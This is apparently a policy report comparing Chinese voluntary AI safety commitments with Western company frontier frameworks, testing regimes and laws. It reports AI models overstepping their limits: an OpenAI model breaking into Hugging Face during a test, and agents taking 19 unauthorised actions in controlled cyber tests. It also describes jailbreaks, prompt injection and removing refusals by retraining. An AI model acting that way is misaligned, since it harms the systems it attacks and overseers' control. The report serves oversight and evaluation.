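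The thresholds also change. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that a model that dramatically sped up research would not cross the automated research threshold if the overall pace of progress stayed constant. The change came in the fifth version of the policy in less than five months. Anthropic lists its changes in a public log, whereas CAICT didn't mention in its 2025 announcement that the Chinese drafters had removed "uncontrollable elements".

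### OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The company is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each danger has two thresholds. These are the ones for cyberattacks:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
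|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place before release, secure the model, and guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

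At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's framework says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The critique did call the new structure more sensible than the old one, and it welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company.

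The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion, on the grounds that it didn't fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI still had to deal with its own part.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both developments as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment.

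OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also paid for more monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties precautions to measured capability can fail in this way, since a developer that underestimates a model won't take the precautions in time.

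On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other monitoring would provide further protection.

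OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

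OpenAI delayed its own product, accepted extra costs and restricted what customers could do. Still, only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI itself wrote the safeguards, tested them and judged the results. It also continued smaller-scale work during part of that time, although the framework calls for a halt at the Critical level. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical. By the time it did, it considered the safeguards ready, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the rule constrained the company.

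OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted its systems. It appears not to have released a replacement by December. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described sandboxes for research, closer monitoring when its own staff use models, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI was also still using the Critical label. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that OpenAI had released a specialised hacking model only to a small group of vetted customers.

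### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), maintained by Google DeepMind, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The risks include misuse, misaligned models and automated AI research. Earlier versions already included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the misuse risks. In 2025, Google added harmful manipulation, which iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes as a model's power to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

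The April 2026 version of Google's framework raises the level of security that the company wants for models at risk of misuse. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the new standard covers threats from insiders and from well-resourced groups other than states. The analysis considers the update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin. Google still relies mainly on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

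Meta is a closer comparison for most Chinese developers because it also publishes model weights. Meta says its updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework defines threat models, test procedures and deployment thresholds for its most advanced models. The 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under that version, Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that made such an attack possible for the first time, unless it could reduce the risk. Meta's own leadership made these decisions.

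Meta has recently released models both with and without open weights. Muse Spark was its first model without them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Four months later, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's example shows that a developer can favour open weights and still publish thresholds, so DeepSeek and Alibaba can't plausibly argue that their way of releasing models prevents them from publishing thresholds.

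### The documents on five points

| | 2025 Commitments Framework | Shanghai AI Lab framework | Company frameworks abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | None; refers to misuse in "high-risk scenarios" | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, loss of control | Mostly the same, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion |
| Thresholds | None; companies set their own baselines | Yellow and red lines | All four companies have them |
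| Duty to withhold or pause | None | Suspend development, deployment or both in the red zone | OpenAI: yes, until it judges safeguards sufficient; Anthropic: delay promised in two situations |
| Open weights | "Appropriate" measures on release | Covered in the companion document of November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI set no separate thresholds for them; Meta publishes weights and has deployment thresholds |
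| Breadth | Also covers reliability, data, infrastructure and public education | Also covers accidents and risks to society | Mainly severe harm; companies deal with other problems elsewhere |

**Severe risks and thresholds.** The lab's two lines work much like OpenAI's two levels. At the lower one, a developer adds safeguards and controls access, and at the higher one it stops. But the two documents place help with biological weapons at different levels. In OpenAI's framework, a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon is at the High level, so OpenAI may release it with strong safeguards. In the lab's framework, lowering the barriers to harmful biological agents is a red line, which calls for suspension.

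This makes the lab look considerably stricter than OpenAI, but the difference is smaller in practice because the lab also considers who can use a model and how well its safeguards work. A developer could add protections, assess the model again and move it out of the red zone. OpenAI and the lab might then reach the same decision about the same model.

None of these thresholds is an exact limit. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed one. The lab's framework leaves similar room for judgment about how realistic a threat is. Even so, both are much clearer than the Chinese commitments because they name the harm that the developer has to consider, whereas a company that says its baseline "meets actual needs" hasn't told readers which risks it has in mind.

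The lab's rule on pausing in the red zone has no exception for competition. Anthropic's policy has one, so the Chinese document is stricter on this point. But it is easier to write a strict rule for other people, and the lab doesn't have to explain to investors why a product is late. OpenAI's framework led to a delay in August 2026, despite its vague standard for safeguards.

METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company policies, though it notes that each policy takes its own approach. Anthropic's revision suggests that such conditions may not last if companies think their rivals will ignore them. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would face the same competitive pressure that Anthropic describes if it alone promised to hold back dangerous models. A joint code could help by having every signatory accept the same duty at once, but CAICT hasn't used one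 for this purpose.

The Chinese commitments cover poisoned training data, customers' files and mistakes in fields such as medicine, none of which is a main subject of the American frameworks. American companies also address safety outside these frameworks. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI (2026) has a separate framework that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Chinese code is broader than any one of these frameworks, but that is weak evidence that its signatories do more about everyday safety.

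### An open-weight model that can help with cyberattacks

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a new model. Its testers find that the model can automate an attack on a reasonably well-protected company network, from finding a way in to stealing files. The model normally refuses, but the testers remove its refusals with a little retraining. The model can't break into most critical systems by itself, so it would be at OpenAI's High level rather than Critical.

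| Document | What the company would have to do before release | Could it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Commitments Framework | Red-team the model, take "appropriate" measures, guard against misuse if it regards cyberattacks as a high-risk scenario, and disclose the model's limits | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab framework | Decide whether the model is in the yellow or red zone, then control access or suspend the release | Not while the model is in either zone |
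| Zhipu and Concordia AI's recommendations | Test the version without refusals, then restrict, stage or suspend the release | Probably not yet |
| Anthropic | Publish a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed | The policy has no cyber threshold to prevent it |
| OpenAI | Put safeguards and security controls in place that meet its High standard | Very unlikely |
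| Google | Decide whether the model has reached its cyber threshold and, if so, apply safeguards and stronger security | Very unlikely above the threshold |
| Meta | Test the model against its deployment thresholds | Not above the threshold, if the 2025 rule still applies |

The 2025 Commitments Framework is the loosest of these documents because the company can complete every required step and still publish the model. A licence that forbids hacking and a warning about the model's cyber capabilities could pass as "appropriate" measures, although neither would stop a criminal.

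OpenAI's framework would be hard to satisfy if the model's weights were public. Anyone could remove the refusals, so they would offer little protection against misuse. The security controls are meant partly to keep the model from people who might misuse it, so they make little sense if the company gives it to everyone. Google's new security standard creates the same difficulty. Neither company needs a special rule against releasing this model's weights, because the ordinary requirements would be almost impossible to meet after the release.

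A company that followed only Anthropic's policy could publish the model without crossing any of the four thresholds, provided the model was dangerous only in cyberattacks. This does not mean Anthropic would publish such a model, since it develops closed models and its other policies restrict harmful use. But the Shanghai AI Lab framework gives clearer instructions on this risk.

If similar models were already available, Zhipu and Concordia AI's recommendations might be less demanding. OpenAI's framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the threshold for stopping development depended on whether a model enabled an attack that nothing else did. The company in this example could therefore point to a competitor's model and argue that its own would make little difference.

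Instead of cancelling the release, the company could run the model on its own servers, check who its customers are and give defenders access first, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Security teams would then have time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. The company could publish the weights later if the danger fell, but in the meantime it would lose some of the users who chose its models because they could download them.

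## Who checks the promises, and what happens if one is broken?

CAICT organises the Chinese commitments and is the main body that checks them. It asks companies what they do and tests some of their models, but it has not explained how it confirms the companies' answers. Neither version of the commitments sets a penalty for a company that breaks them. Chinese law does have penalties, but they mostly concern the content AI services provide to the public and how companies handle data.

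### Collecting the companies' answers

CAICT promised when it announced the 2025 revision to put the text into practice through "disclosure" (披露行动) and "test verification" (测试验证). Disclosure had already begun under the 2024 pledge. CAICT had been collecting examples from signatories since March 2025, and in July CAICT and AIIA published short summaries of 43 practices from 18 companies on their new website.

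According to CAICT's January 2026 report, the summaries cover the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. An outsider would need to know about these to judge the first four commitments. But Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and learned little from them about individual companies. For example, a reader might learn that signatories red-team their models, but not whether DeepSeek did so before releasing R1 or what its testers found.

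Verification was supposed to follow, but in January 2026 CAICT still described it as a future step. It suggested that the industry could use pledges, trials in controlled settings and work with third parties to ensure that companies' disclosures are true. This implies that nobody had systematically checked the 43 practices by then.

Vague summaries also make verification harder. If a company says it tested a particular model for two weeks with ten outside specialists, an auditor can ask for the contracts and the results. A statement that companies attach importance to red-teaming gives an auditor much less to check.

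Companies can report individually. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports under a G7 scheme that began in February 2025. In them, 19 organisations described how they develop advanced AI. These are also the organisations' own accounts, but readers can see which organisation made each promise. CAICT knows about this kind of reporting, since its January report praises Microsoft for publishing a responsible AI report two years in a row.

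### What CAICT's benchmark tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, eight months before the pledge. More than 30 organisations helped start it through AIIA. Testers give a model questions and instructions, and use over 20 attack methods to get past its safeguards. One is prompt injection, which means inserting instructions that override the developer's.

The benchmark has more than a million test items in three groups: "bottom lines and red lines", data security, and social ethics. The red lines here concern content and legal compliance, unlike those in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. In 2025, CAICT reorganised the benchmark around content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks, so its stated scope is now broader.

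According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a CAICT report of November 2025 found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but test for different things. Foreign benchmarks tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones tend to focus on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. In the same report, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near future. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had warned about them that July.

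A good result on the benchmark is therefore useful evidence about offensive or illegal content, but much weaker evidence that a signatory has dealt with the misuse risks in the new commitment VI.

The tests have found problems. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A user who sees only the final answer could miss this. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to trick it. CAICT named R1 but not the second model, and ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its results.

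### Fifteen coding models

The most informative results come from CAICT's test of open-source coding models, which included nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had signed the 2024 pledge. CAICT published the grades in July 2025 and the full results in November.

The testers looked at two kinds of failure. A model might malfunction, for instance by writing faulty code, or it might help someone who wants to write malware. They used three types of task:

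| Task | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explains a program in words | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

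The models also refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. It warned that coding models could enable large-scale cyberattacks without human operators.

These results do not show that any company broke commitment II, which requires red-teaming but does not forbid releasing a model with known weaknesses. To show a breach, CAICT would need the company's own test records.

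It is also unclear what the grades led to. Neither Concordia AI nor ChinAI reports that CAICT asked the makers of the two high-risk models to fix or withdraw them.

Companies that wanted CAICT to test their products in the 2026 round had to register. CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme covered the safety of coding models, as well as AI smartphones, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work.

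Because registration is voluntary, a company expecting a bad grade can stay away. Certificates might make this problem worse. If CAICT names the companies that pass and keeps the others anonymous, the public will mostly see good results. The 2025 test had less of this problem because CAICT could download the models and test them without their makers' agreement.

### One organisation with several jobs

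CAICT led the drafting of the pledge and keeps the list of signatories. It also collects the signatories' practices, tests their models and issues the certificates. It is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk and runs a database of AI vulnerabilities.

Combining these jobs has advantages. CAICT's testers understand the models, and companies probably answer its questions more readily than they would an unfamiliar organization's. CAICT can also use what it learns from tests to improve the pledge.

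CAICT needs companies to keep taking part. If it publicly accused Alibaba of breaking a commitment, other companies might disclose less or decline the next round of tests. An accusation would also reflect badly on a scheme that CAICT has presented to foreign visitors as a success.

Some signatories are also involved in this work. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their support. Ant Group, which also signed, helped test R1, a model made by fellow signatory DeepSeek. Technical bodies often rely on company experts in this way, and CAICT would find it hard to design realistic tests without them, but the companies therefore help shape the tests that will be used on their own or their competitors' models.

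This doesn't show that CAICT softens its tests. It published grades that rated 11 of the 15 coding models as medium or high risk, and it tested China's best-known AI start-up. The conflict of interest seems more likely to affect what it publishes about each company and how it responds to a bad result.

A second tester may not solve this. Another centre has begun to build its own safety benchmark because it considers current frameworks inadequate, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Two sets of tests could expose mistakes in either one, but this centre answers to the same ministry as CAICT and was also recruiting companies to help build its benchmark.

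CnAISDA does not supervise companies either. After the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024, many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models, but CnAISDA did not take on that role, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

### Complaints, expulsion and penalties

Neither the 2024 commitments nor the 2025 revision includes a complaints procedure, a rule for expelling signatories or any penalty. Under both texts, signatories accept oversight by stakeholders in general, but neither text specifies where to send a complaint or requires a reply.

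The two agent pledges of 2026 do not appear to be stricter, as press accounts of them mention no sanctions.

If an employee revealed that a signatory had released a chatbot without any red-teaming, in breach of commitment II, CAICT could ask the company for an explanation, remove its name from the website, refuse it a certificate or do nothing. All the original signatories were still on the list in July 2025, so CAICT had not expelled anyone by then.

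The company might worry more about the ministry that oversees CAICT, since a private conversation with an official could be more persuasive than a fine. This pressure may well work, but outsiders can't see it, so they can't tell whether a company broke a promise and fixed the problem or never broke it.

Courts also look unlikely to enforce the commitments. A company that advertised safety tests it had never carried out might break Chinese rules against misleading publicity. But the case would be about false advertising, and those rules would not help against a company that said nothing about its tests.

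The Seoul Commitments have no penalties either, but their deadline for publishing a framework makes at least one kind of failure easy to see.

### What Chinese law already requires

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow binding rules, whether or not they have signed voluntary commitments. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers the main public chatbots.

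The Measures also provide many of the checks and penalties that the pledge lacks. Providers must set up a way for users to complain, and users can also report a service to the authorities. Officials may inspect a provider, which then has to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can penalise it under China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. If those laws set no penalty and the case is serious, officials can order the provider to suspend the service.

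Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. Some are visible, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture, and others are stored in a file's metadata for software to read. CAICT admits that short-video platforms still carry a lot of unlabelled AI content, partly because detecting hidden labels is unreliable and expensive.

The regulator also runs campaigns against particular abuses. In 2025, for example, it targeted the misuse of AI and problems with platforms' algorithms.

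The table shows roughly how far these rules support the 2024 commitments.

| Commitment | What the law requires | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| I. Teams and risk management | An assessment before some public services launch | Risk baselines; measures for open-source releases |
| II. Model testing | Evidence that a service's content is acceptable | Red-teaming before every release and update |
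| III. Data security | Lawful sources of training data, steps to improve its quality, and protection of users' data | Specific defences against data poisoning |
| IV. Infrastructure security | General cybersecurity duties | Penetration tests designed for AI systems |
| V. Transparency | Labels on AI content; a public statement of whom a service is for and how to use it | A full account of a model's limits and risks |
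| VI. Frontier research | Very little | Research on agents and other new applications |

The law therefore gives most support to commitment III and to the parts of commitments II and V that concern content. A regulator may act against a signatory that is careless with users' private files. Never studying whether its agents resist being switched off would break a signatory's promise but probably not the law.

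National standards fill in some of the detail. *Cybersecurity Technology*, the standard on generative AI services, covers procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, questions how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

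In an interview that ChinAI summarises, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. They rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly. Commitment II asks for more than this, so it matters a good deal whether anyone checks that developers comply.

The Measures apply to services, which leaves a gap for open-weight models. A developer that runs a chatbot in China must follow them, but one that only uploads a model's weights to a foreign website may not be providing a service to the Chinese public. A company that later builds a chatbot on the model would have to file it, but might know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

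A broader law could close some of these gaps, but none exists yet. The government announced in May 2026 that it would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to the industry digest 网信产业动态周报.

### Who checks companies abroad

American companies have promised outsiders more access than the Chinese signatories have. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged the same. Such evaluators could see unpublished test results and ask staff why they went ahead with a release. But the promises are voluntary, and the value of the arrangement depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

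Government testers also publish findings about named companies. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during controlled cyber tests. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, the hub of CnAISDA, discusses this report in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. CAICT's results are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell which developer has a problem.

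Academics can check companies without special access if enough information is public. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made in 2023. They wrote detailed criteria and compared each company's public behaviour with them. This method can't detect good work that a company keeps secret, which gives companies a reason to publish. Researchers could score the Chinese signatories in the same way, although CAICT's summaries would give them little information to use.

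Some American promises have no stronger backing than the Chinese ones. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that ignored it would be in much the same position as a Chinese company that ignored CAICT's pledge, although the accord, unlike the pledge, specifically commits companies to having an auditor.

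Audits in Illinois, due from 2028, would add a check that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The European Union already has stronger powers. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

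### Which foreign checks reach Chinese developers?

| Check | Legal force | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Only those two companies |
| White House accord | None | Six American companies |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes | Uncertain for a developer with no business in the state |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Any developer that puts a model on the EU market |
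| Tests by foreign governments | None over the developer | Any model the testers can obtain |

The EU's rules are the most important for Chinese companies because they apply to any developer that offers its models in Europe, so a company such as Alibaba would be covered even if it trained its models in Hangzhou. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the EU considers the model a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU therefore has more power over some Chinese frontier models than CAICT has under the pledge.

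Enforcement could still be difficult. The Commission can order a company to stop offering a model in Europe, but people there may already have copies of the weights. A developer without European offices or revenue might also have little to lose by ignoring a fine. The rules should most influence companies that want European customers, so Alibaba has more reason to comply than a start-up that only posts its weights online.

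Foreign governments can test an open-weight model without asking permission. In July 2026, for example, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged the safeguards and security of Zhipu's latest model to be mixed (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI can't make Zhipu fix the model, but it did publish the result and name the company.

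## Have the signatories done what they promised?

A few signatories have visibly done some of what they promised, and no signatory is known to have clearly broken the pledge. This is only limited evidence of compliance, because the 2024 text sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and most of the companies publish so little about their testing that a breach would be hard to notice.

The clearest example of a signatory acting on its promises is Zhipu, which held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests when it released the model in August 2026. That autumn, Moonshot AI made a model worse at hacking, but it is not among the 22 reported signatories. ByteDance also set up a safety department in its research unit, but only its cloud subsidiary signed the commitments.

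| Promise | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams (commitment I) | Most signatories probably have one; few have shown what it can do |
| Testing before release (II) | Good evidence for GLM-5.3, little for other models |
| Safeguards for open releases (I) | Some measures, with poor results in outside tests |
| Transparency (V) | Uneven, even between models from the same company |
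| Frontier research (VI) | Some work on agents, little sign of work on loss of control |

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how the signatories protect their data and infrastructure, so they cannot fairly judge compliance with commitments III and IV.

### A weak safeguard is not a broken promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says the model refused no tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its ability to do such tasks.

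This is a bad result, but it doesn't show that Zhipu broke commitment II, which requires testing but sets no pass mark.

It is harder to judge whether Zhipu kept its promise to take "appropriate" measures when releasing a model openly. It broke that promise if it did nothing to limit harmful use of GLM-5.2, and the model's failure to refuse anything suggests that it did little. But Zhipu could point to protections on its hosted service, or argue that a model for security work shouldn't refuse such tasks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but while specialists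 disagree about whether such models help defenders more than attackers, a company can defend almost any level of protection as "appropriate".

Some American models also have weak safeguards. The nonprofit Far.ai found that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's protections on many subjects. However, xAI and Google can patch those models, while Zhipu can't patch copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded.

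Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers more developers. Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 companies worldwide. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards and 20% scored below 60. No Chinese model family scored above 80 on every test; only the Claude and GPT families did. The platform also tested honesty with MASK, because a model that misreports its abilities or actions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, and 30% scored below 50.

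By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI was reporting better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and its next update announced the severalfold rise in risk indices. A model that refuses more requests may still be more dangerous if it has become much better at hacking. These trends cover developers worldwide, so they can't show whether signing the Chinese pledge made a company's models safer.

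### Safety teams

In an internal email in October 2026, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a new department for model alignment and preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the department's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. The department absorbs Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models. It will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and monitor risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

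Seed is also recruiting 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed has promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams building its frontier models.

Commitment I requires only a leader and a specialist team, so this plan goes well beyond it. The direct line to Wu may matter more than the ten new posts, because a safety team low in a large company's hierarchy often can't get other departments to act. But the duties that Lianhe Zaobao lists don't include stopping a release, and most are still only planned.

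If the signature of ByteDance's cloud subsidiary binds only that business, Seed has done something it had not promised to do. If the signature binds the whole group, ByteDance was probably already meeting this part of commitment I through its Responsible AI team.

ByteDance had reportedly created another department with "safety" in its name two months earlier. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the unit grew out of a global data team, and it sources, generates, cleans and checks training data. That work is closer to commitment III, on data security, than to the frontier risks that Seed's department will study.

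Press reports describe Seed as the first frontier lab in China to have a separate department for safety and alignment. Most Chinese developers have handled this work as part of general corporate compliance. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, give a similar account from that year's World AI Conference, where their contacts said labs followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. This account is an informed impression based on conversations with unnamed people, so it can't show how common the attitude is.

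A compliance team can satisfy commitment I, but it will naturally concentrate on existing rules, and few Chinese rules deal with frontier risks. There is even less evidence that companies have set the risk baselines they promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited Zhipu's leaders with speaking more explicitly about existential risk, but found that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans or credible internal monitoring. It made the same criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

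### Testing before release

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu worked with vetted security partners on this evaluation and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

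Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes him, citing a Reuters report.

The release also shows why it matters that commitment II covers updates. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Zhipu attributed the latest gains to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of data. A company that tested only new base models would have missed the increase in hacking ability.

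Zhipu probably kept its promise. It described the two weeks of tests as additional, and it already had reason at launch to warn people about the model's abilities. But it launched the model before this extra evaluation, so delaying the release of the weights could only protect against misuse of downloaded copies. Zhipu could have extended the delay after a bad result, but announcing a fixed two-week wait in advance suggests that it expected to publish the weights.

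The evidence on DeepSeek is much thinner. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported internal tests on the word of one unnamed person. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* claims that Chinese companies don't test for dangerous capabilities before deploying new frontier models. That claim is too sweeping, since a company may test without publishing anything, and Zhipu's work on GLM-5.3 is at least a partial exception. But one anonymous source is weak evidence that DeepSeek runs such tests.

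DeepSeek's models have needed testing. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, measured the percentage of tasks that several of these models solved on two hacking benchmarks.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |

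DeepSeek released all three of its models after signing the pledge. R1-0528, an update released about four months after the original R1, solved twice as many Cybench tasks. Under commitment II, DeepSeek should have red-teamed both versions. Cybench scores measure ability, so they can't show whether DeepSeek did this or how readily its models help attackers. DeepSeek could show whether it red-teamed each version by publishing the dates, methods and results of its tests.

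### Safeguards on open models

The American and British governments' testing institutes jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. In one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST. In another, the testers asked for working attacks on flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 gained full control over what code would run in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

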